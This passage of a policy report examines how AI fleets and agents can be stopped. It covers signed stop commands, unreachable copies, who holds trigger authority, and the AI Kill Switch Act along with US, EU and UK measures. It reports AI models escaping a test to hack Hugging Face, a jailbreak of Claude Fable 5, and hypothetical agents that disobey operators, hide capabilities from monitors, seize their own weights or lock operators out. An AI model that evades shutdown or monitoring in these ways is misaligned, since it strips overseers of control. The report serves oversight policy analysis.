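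The cause remains unclear. Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* reported that the tracking system had mistaken lost reception for an attempted theft. This is plausible, because Porsche's *Car Connect Services* lists jamming among the signs of theft the system detects, and jammed and failed signals look much the same from inside a car. A Rolf representative suggested that somebody might have disabled the cars deliberately, but no evidence of this has emerged. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche said that the system was a country-specific version for which it was not responsible, and that other markets were unaffected.

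The company had suspended its business in Russia in 2022, so owners and dealers had to find their own fixes. Some owners restarted the alarm module or disconnected the battery for up to ten hours, and Rolf removed modules. A thief with enough time could presumably do the same. Any method of recovering from a false stop can also be used to get around a real one. Companies that build stop systems also need to plan for units still in use if they leave the market or go out of business.

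A local rule could have helped here. If the car had treated lost reception as theft only when it was also moving without its key, a network fault alone would not have immobilised it. The rule can also depend on what the unit is doing, since preventing a parked car from starting strands its owner, while cutting the engine on a motorway can kill people. So when permission expires, a vehicle should finish its manoeuvre and halt at the next safe place.

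Cloudflare now sorts its systems by what they should do when they can't read a new configuration. Where possible, they keep using the last version that worked, which engineers call failing stale. Otherwise they either fail open, which lets traffic through with reduced protection, or fail closed, which blocks it. The choice depends on whether reduced service is better than none.

For AI agents, the designer can make this choice separately for each permission. A hospital scheduling agent that loses contact could lose permission to cancel shifts after five minutes and to offer new ones after an hour, but continue to show nurses the existing rota for a day. The most dangerous permissions then expire quickly, while a short network fault disrupts the hospital very little. However, an agent that fails stale will keep following the last instruction it received, even if that instruction is the harmful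 one.

### Protecting the stop command

Anyone who can send a stop order can halt the fleet when stopping is most dangerous, so the command is an obvious target. An intruder may also want to block a real stop order. Four protections are worth building in from the start.

Each order needs a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that every unit can check. The signed text should include a serial number, an expiry time and the units that must stop, so that nobody can record an order and send it again later. Renewals need the same protection, or an intruder could keep a unit running by replaying old ones. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who takes the renewal service offline. When Intoxalock paused its own systems as a precaution, drivers were stranded even though nobody had forged an order.

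Each key should also stop only part of the fleet. If a taxi company divides its fleet into 20 zones of about equal size, each with its own key, a thief with one key can halt only about a twentieth of the cars. A fleet-wide order can then require approval from several people. Automatic triggers need a limit too. After its October outage, Amazon planned a cap on how much capacity one of its traffic-distribution systems can remove when health checks fail, according to InfoQ (2025). Such a cap keeps a faulty health check from removing too much working equipment. It would also slow a justified stop, so someone on duty should be able to lift it.

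The stop command should travel over a network path that doesn't depend on the systems it may have to stop. During Cloudflare's 2025 outages, the company's own security tools kept staff from reaching the systems they needed to repair. In November, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services. The stop service should have its own login system and, if possible, a different cloud provider and mobile network from the fleet's. The backup path should require the same signatures as the main one, because it gives an intruder another way in.

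Logs should record who gave each order, which units received it and what state they ended up in. The fleet's agents must not be able to change the logs, and neither should the person who gave the order. A unit's confirmation proves only that it received the message. To verify that an agent has halted, staff can check whether the payment service is still receiving requests from that agent's account.

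All of this security makes missed stops more likely. The key may be in a safe across town, or it may have expired unnoticed. Matching the checks to the size of the stop can limit the problem. A supervisor could halt one depot's robots with an ordinary login, while a nationwide halt would require the key in the safe. The operator also needs an alarm that warns staff well before any key expires.

### Copies that no command can reach

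A stop command reaches only the units the operator knows about and still controls. Knight's technician missed one server out of eight. An operator with thousands of copies will probably miss some too, unless a program compares the list of units with the accounts and network addresses actually in use.

Some copies run on a customer's own computers, where only the customer can halt them. Others, such as one running a robot in a mine, are offline and will stop only when their permission expires. An operator should know how much of the fleet it can halt and how fast. Out of 10,000 copies, for example, 9,600 might halt within a minute and another 300 within a day, while the last 100 depend on a phone call to a customer. Telling officials only that the company can stop its fleet in a minute would mislead them about the 400 copies that take longer.

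A developer can't enforce a stop command on downloaded weights. It can include a heartbeat check in the program it publishes with a model, but anyone with the weights can run them in a different program without the check. The same is true of stolen weights. The developer can block such copies from its own services, but it can't count the copies on private machines or send them a stop command.

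## Deciding who may order a stop

Trigger authority is the right to send a stop order, either in law or under an organisation's own rules. It is separate from the technical ability to send one, which is controlled by signatures and keys. An engineer on the night shift may hold the key but need permission to use it, while a minister with the legal power to order a stop may not know whom to contact.

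### Seven possible trigger holders

In this table, the operator is the company that runs the fleet and the developer is the company that made the fleet's AI model, though one company may be both. The times are rough estimates.

| Who | Knows most about | Can act within | Loses by stopping | Likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or passenger | What one unit is doing now | Seconds | Their own trip or task | Everyone else who relies on the fleet |
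| Operator | The whole fleet and its customers | Minutes | Revenue and customers | Harm to people who aren't customers |
| Developer | Faults in the model | Minutes to hours | Revenue from every operator | What each operator uses the model for |
| Cloud or network owner | Traffic and power use | Minutes, once somebody asks | Fees, and perhaps a lawsuit | Work that is half done |
| Emergency services | The street or building that must be clear | Minutes | Almost nothing | Harm elsewhere or later |
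| Regulator | Reports from several companies | Hours to days | Little, unless people trace the damage to its order | Dependants it has never heard of |
| Court | The evidence both sides bring | Days to months | Nothing | Anyone who isn't a party to the case |

People close to the harm can act fastest but see only a small part of the fleet. A passenger whose taxi is heading for a barrier should be able to stop it without asking anyone, but can't know whether other cars have the same fault. A regulator might spot a fault that several companies share, but it won't know that a hospital ward is waiting for a nurse to accept a shift.

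The people who might order a stop differ in their incentives as much as in their knowledge. Suppose a fault will do £1 million of harm if the fleet keeps running. Stopping would do £300,000 of harm to other people and cost the operator £200,000 in revenue, a total of £500,000, so it is clearly right. But the operator expects lawsuits to make it pay for only a tenth of the harm from the fault, and refunds to make it pay for a fifth of the harm from the stop. It therefore expects to lose £260,000 by stopping but only £100,000 by carrying on, so it keeps the fleet running.

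A regulator may make the opposite mistake and order a stop that does more harm than the fault. Suppose it expects to take half the blame for harm from a fault it leaves running, but only a twentieth of the blame for harm from a stop, because few people will connect an understaffed ward with an order to an AI company. If the fault would do £200,000 of harm and the stop £1 million, the regulator weighs £100,000 against £50,000 and orders the stop. These shares are invented, and a regulator that has just caused a well-publicised stoppage may become too reluctant to order another.

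Developers also don't always notice a problem quickly. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, operated unchecked on the internet for four days. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* says that a developer who sees a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. Both sources advocate government kill switches. A regulator with that power would have made no difference during those four days unless it had noticed the escape.

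People with the authority to stop a system may not use that authority, as the unused stops in Perez's incident data showed. Whoever holds it should therefore have a duty to decide whether to order a stop, and to record the decision, within a set time after an alarm.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop any fleet using those chips by not renewing its licence. As with any permission that expires, a paperwork backlog could unintentionally stop a hospital's agents.

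### How finance divides the power to halt

Stock markets already let several parties halt the same activity, each on a different scale. A trader can switch off one algorithm. European Union rules require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once. The firm must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Its compliance staff must always have either access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who does, so the decision isn't left to traders who are losing money.

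Brokers form another layer of control. Since 2010, a US rule has required brokers that give clients access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker, not the client, must control these checks. The exchange can halt trading in one share or, under the market-wide circuit breakers, in all of them. In the EU, an exchange must also be able to cancel a member's orders when the member's own system can't.

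Each layer in this arrangement can act on what it sees without permission from the one below. An exchange that receives a million duplicate orders can act without knowing why an algorithm is producing them. A fleet designer can copy this by letting a cloud company suspend one customer's agents when they flood the network, while leaving judgements about the model to its developer.

The layers in finance are easier to use because most of the halts are mild. Cancelling an unfilled trading order leaves nothing half done, although the firm still owns the shares it has already bought and can lose money on them. A cloud company that switches off a hospital's scheduling agents causes much more disruption. Having more parties who can each trigger a stop alone also means more false stops, so the parties who know least about the fleet should get the mildest switches.

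### Emergency officials and robotaxis

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gives emergency officials a limited power over driverless cars. An official can send a company a message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The requirement took effect in July 2026, after the San Francisco blackout.

This divides the decision sensibly, because a fire officer knows which street the engines need but not which cars have passengers or enough charge. The company still decides how the cars leave and where they go. The power works badly when the company can't carry out the instruction, as with the car that stayed in a fire crew's way during the blackout.

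The approval required should also depend on the size of the area. An official who can close a street to robotaxis without consulting anyone should need someone else's agreement to close a city. Closing two blocks inconveniences a few passengers, but a message covering a whole city would amount to a citywide stop and leave the cars with nowhere to go.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a developer to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

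The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. CISA would revise both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

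These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines four kinds.

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
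3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing don't count.

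When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated set of measures, but does not have to impose that requirement. The measures are slowing the system, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

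Before using the emergency power, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users where practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

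A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order if it files within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For each day of defiance, the larger fine would take about two weeks of revenue from a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, but only about three and a half hours of revenue from one that earns $50 billion. The maximum fine would deter the smallest companies covered by the bill far more than the largest, whose models probably have the most dependants.

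### How the bill would handle a hazardous stop

Suppose the hospital scheduling company rents its model from a large AI lab. An agent using the same model in a power company's control room disobeys its operator, which is a covered incident. The Secretary orders the lab to shut the model down.

The scheduling company has done nothing wrong and earns far less than $500 million, so the bill gives it no right to petition. It should receive a notice, but the bill doesn't require one before the stop. If the lab uses its full 48 hours and the Secretary then stays silent for five days, the refusal takes effect a week after the order, but the intensive care ward in the earlier inventory could wait only one hour for a replacement nurse.

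The test for an order doesn't require anyone to consider how stopping the model would affect the ward. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which covers the harm from running the model but not the harm from stopping it. A court might read "proportionate" more broadly, and a careful Secretary would ask about hospitals anyway. But the risk to critical infrastructure is listed only among the matters to weigh when writing the rules, not as a condition of an order.

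Similarly, the list of actions named for an emergency order omits moving to a backup, though the wording is open enough that the Secretary could probably order it. But 200 hospitals can't move to a backup in an afternoon if the rules never required them to have one. Orders also have no expiry date, so a shutdown could continue after the danger had passed because nobody had got round to lifting it.

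The power can also come too late. If a taxi fleet's cars began to misread red lights, that mistake probably would not count as pursuing an unintended goal. Even if the bill covered the taxi company, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage. State regulators could act sooner, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

Congress could fix much of this without weakening the power. It could require the Secretary to write down an estimate of the harm the stop would cause before issuing an order, or within a day afterward if minutes matter. It could give operators of essential services the right to request a short exemption. It could also have each order expire after 72 hours unless the Secretary renewed it and gave reasons.

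### The dispute over the bill

Most objections to kill-switch laws concern their vagueness. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names one official to give the order. It is less clear about what stops, because a single model can be part of thousands of products and an order can apply to one account or all of them. It is least clear about when a shutdown is justified, since loss of control could include both a single act of disobedience by an agent at a power company and a model copying itself across the internet.

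The sponsors made their case three months earlier, in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu wants the government to have a clear authority and process for shutting down a rogue model. This reasonably answers the charge of vagueness, because the government has so far improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governed when the department should do so. Lieu and Moran also say the graduated measures would help match the response to the incident.

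Supporters of the bill also argue that a reliable stop lets companies move faster. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network. The comparison fits the duty to build a switch better than the power to order its use, because the Secretary can't see the wards a stop would affect the way a driver can see the road. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the question was about companies' ability to shut systems down, so the result doesn't show who voters think should give the order.

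The text also does not fully match its supporters' descriptions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophic harm. That phrase appears in the part about graduated measures, while an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred.

The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which its sponsors present it as answering. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the attack began during an internal test at OpenAI and involved a model the company had not released. OpenAI could argue that the bill's exception for structured testing applies, or that the bill doesn't cover a model nobody else can use. The government could reply that the exception ended when the model got out of the test environment. Congress should settle this in the bill's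 text so that it isn't disputed during an emergency.

Other opponents think the whole idea is misconceived. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario it traces to science fiction, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. If that happened, an order to the developer would achieve little. Officials would have to go to the owners of the data centre or the network, but the bill's emergency orders go only to companies that offer a covered AI system.

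### Other American measures

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, addressed the harm from stopping more directly. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and, when doing so, to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That risk would have been considered at the time of the shutdown, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act leaves it to the rulemaking. But SB 1047 left the decision to the developer, which has an interest in exaggerating the disruption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

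Two years later Newsom took up the idea himself. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) announced that experts would have two months to recommend changes to California law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models and an independent organisation to check continually that it works. The order itself created no power to stop anything.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), experts recommended in November that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The published summary doesn't define an emergency or mention the harm a shutdown could do. The state did consult its Office of Emergency Services, which helps because the office's staff would have to deal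 with some of that harm. These are still recommendations, and the state would need a new law to order a shutdown.

Feldgoise and colleagues list other proposals in Congress that would require kill switches, including Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from the Republican Thomas Kean. Both bills were still proposals in November.

If federal and state officials can both order a stop, a company could receive an order to halt from one and permission to run from the other. The fleet would then stop, because running would require both to agree. Anyone who depends on the service and wants it back would have to persuade both governments, even though neither may know the service exists.

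### The European "stop" button and the British refusal

The European Union's AI Act places the power to order a stop much closer to the user. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. At a hospital, the person overseeing the system might be the duty manager, who knows which wards are short of nurses. The duty manager can't stop systems with the same fault at other hospitals, so the requirement is more useful when one unit is faulty than when the whole fleet is. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

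*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment, and Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members also signed it.

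The amendment has better accountability provisions than the American bill. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to hold regular exercises. If the government stepped in to enforce the rules, for example by closing premises, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

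The clause also does not require a minister to compare the harm a shutdown could cause with the harm it is meant to prevent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, which shutting down a data centre could itself cause. A minister could therefore satisfy the test for ordering a shutdown while making the disruption worse.

On 4 September 2026, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere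 (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

That argument is sound for a model that attacks Britain from servers abroad. It is much weaker for a fleet doing harm within Britain, such as faulty scheduling agents in hospitals, because stopping those agents helps patients whatever happens elsewhere. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, called it a "vital safety net" for critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

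Ministers oppose both amendments, so neither is likely to become law, though either still could. The bill was still awaiting a major vote in mid-November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Reynolds may be right about the risk, but dependence on foreign models is also a reason to plan for a stop, because another government may order one without asking Britain.

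### A worked allocation

Suppose a company runs 2,000 driverless taxis in four cities. The allocation below is one reasonable way to divide the authority to order a stop, and its numbers are only starting points.

| What stops | Who may order it | Evidence | Approvals | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car | Its passenger, a remote worker, or police or firefighters at the scene | A reason to think this car is in danger or causing it | One | Remote staff review it within two minutes |
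| A few streets | The city's emergency office | An emergency at that place | One | Two hours, then renew |
| One capability in every car | The safety engineer on duty | One confirmed case that other cars would repeat | One, then a second within 30 minutes | Until engineers fix the fault |
| One city | The duty manager | The same fault in several cars, or streets that recovery crews can't clear | Two, one of them from the city's emergency office | Six hours, then renew |
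| Whole fleet, by the company | Five on-call managers | A dangerous fault in shared software, or an intruder in control | Any two of the five | 24 hours, then renew |
| Whole fleet, by the government | The safety regulator | The same, with a written estimate of stop harm | Two senior officials | 72 hours, then renew |

The evidence required rises with the number of people a false stop would hurt, so disabling a capability in all 2,000 cars can require less evidence than stopping 500 cars in one city. After the Cruise collision, for example, a single engineer could reasonably have disabled every car's ability to pull over automatically after a crash. The cars would have kept driving, and if that decision had been wrong, a few would have been left standing in the road after minor bumps.

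Requiring several approvals protects against a rash or dishonest order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that nuclear states use a similar safeguard, requiring more than one party to agree to a launch. Commanders often resist it because it constrains them. But unlike withholding a launch, which is nearly always the safe choice, withholding a stop may leave a dangerous fleet running.

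Approvals also take time, and people don't always answer the phone. Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes at night, independently of the others. If the stop needs two particular managers, the chance that both answer in time is only 64%. If it needs any two of five, the chance is 99.3%, and if it needs any three of five, about 94%. Requiring two of five is a good compromise, provided the five don't all rely on one phone network. If no second manager answers within five minutes, the first should be able to refuse new trips in every city while still calling the others. If an intruder is already steering cars, one manager should be able to order the stop alone.

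Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a car runs a red light in one city, and a remote worker stops it. Six minutes later a car in another city also runs a red light. The whole fleet installed a software update at midnight, and going back to the old version takes 40 minutes. At 2:17 one manager blocks new trips everywhere, and at 2:21 reaches a second manager, who agrees to stop the fleet. The order includes the reason, so the cars leave traffic within a block or two. The four emergency offices receive a map of where each car has parked.

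The company could have stopped the fleet at 2:10, when one car ran a red light, but that car might only have had a dirty camera. Waiting for a second case meant the fleet drove with the fault for six more minutes. Those six minutes would have been more dangerous on a busy afternoon, so the company should probably accept weaker evidence when more cars are on the road.

The levels have to be defined differently for software agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a tool that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios. An account at the hospital scheduling company is roughly equivalent to a city at the taxi company. Each hospital's duty manager could halt the agents there without anyone else's approval, since the manager can see the wards and would have to fill the shifts. The company's engineer could halt one hospital's agents after phoning its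 duty manager, but would need a second approval to halt all 200. The order could list intensive care wards separately, so that the people approving it have to choose between stopping those agents and having a person check each offer before it goes out.

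## Preventing abuse of the power to stop

Anyone with the power to halt a fleet can use it to punish a company, win a negotiation, or cut off a service on the day of a protest. Requiring two signatures does little to prevent this if both signatories want the same thing. Two American disputes in 2026 and a decade of internet shutdowns give some idea of how people use such a power, although the parties to the American disputes still disagree about motives.

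### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend software against attack. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user from both models and kept its other models running.

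Officials cited national security but published neither the order nor their evidence. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Paubox, an email-security company, reported that Amazon's findings convinced officials that people would soon unlock abilities that Anthropic had warned could do serious harm. If officials believed that, waiting for a full investigation would have looked reckless.

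Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response went far beyond what the report supported. Anthropic later defended itself by citing its own tests, in which it said every other model tested, including small and older ones, could produce the same exploit.

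*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, criticises both sides. It points out that Anthropic had described the model as uniquely dangerous and then argued that a jailbreak of it gave attackers nothing new. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary abilities, as Anthropic maintains, but nobody can check that without seeing Amazon's report.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked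 with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The public facts are consistent with either a regulator getting a flaw fixed quickly or a company making concessions to get its product back.

### The legal basis and the effects on customers

Lawyers at first had to guess which law the government had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. That act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence. The department often sends these letters about particular buyers of chips or chip-making equipment in China, but it had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

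Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, later described the letter's two grounds. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the second ground, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using it against every country at once. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

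Because the order is unpublished, outsiders don't know what evidence officials required, whether they considered asking for a better filter first, or whether anyone estimated the effect on customers. They also don't know why the order covered only Anthropic. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

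Customers lost access immediately and without notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every program that called the models, including those that switch to the newest model automatically, and to check that their contracts and data rules allowed a substitute. Mishcon de Reya noted that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, so customers may have had no remedy. The harm was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was still available. The same order could have done far more damage a year after release.

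American customers lost access although the order didn't apply to them, because Anthropic couldn't disconnect only some users at short notice. A designer can avoid this by building ways to stop a fleet by country, customer or task. But separating users by nationality would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, which creates a privacy risk.

### The supply-chain-risk dispute

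The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop either restriction. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

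Anthropic told a court that the phase-out was inconsistent with the ban, since the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying a product that officials called a security risk. But a careful planner would also phase out a service that is dangerous to withdraw, so the phase-out isn't good evidence about whether the fear was real. Other agencies moved much faster: the government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the health department told staff three days after the president's announcement to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The health department apparently began looking for what depended on Claude after the decision to stop using it.

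The Pentagon's main worry was that its supplier, Anthropic, might stop the model. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company could disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation, and said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to the restrictions. Anthropic answered that it had no objection to the operation and could not reach a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The California court found that the government had not rebutted this evidence and noted that it had backed away from the claim of a back door.

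*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position with an argument that doesn't depend on there being a back door. Thayer argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The designation went further by also affecting other companies' dealings with Anthropic.

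Hegseth acted under two laws, and a different court reviewed his use of each. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before acting and misapplied the law. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

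The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. In response to the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch, the judges said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

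Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

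### When a company controls the switch

The Pentagon's fear of a privately controlled off switch has a precedent in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army relies on. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

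Even if only the refusal happened, one executive decided what an army at war could use, and no law required him to give reasons or let anyone appeal. He may have had a good reason, such as fear of escalation, but a buyer has no way to check it at the time.

A supplier's power to stop service depends largely on who runs the equipment. SpaceX operates its own satellites and can limit service by area. Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but it could cut off Fable 5's users within hours because it controlled their access. A buyer who fears a sudden stop can run the model on its own servers, but then the developer also can't halt the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A milder protection is a contract that requires notice before a stop, except in the case of a safety fault, and defines what counts as one.

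### Internet shutdowns as a warning

Governments have much longer experience of switching off the internet. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for Access Now, which campaigns against all shutdowns, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the most common setting, with 125 cases, and another 64 were linked to protests. Myanmar and India together accounted for 160, just over half. The count is a poor measure of severity because blocking a single app and cutting off a whole country each count as one shutdown. It probably also misses some cases.

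A government's official reasons for a shutdown often don't match how it uses the power. Russian authorities justified most of the country's internet disruptions in 2025 as a defence against drones. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* objects that drones don't strictly need mobile internet and that many of the disruptions were in places without drone attacks. Neither point proves bad faith, since some drones do use mobile networks and a commander may act on a false alarm. But a threat that would justify a shutdown in one border region is weak support for shutdowns in nearly every region.

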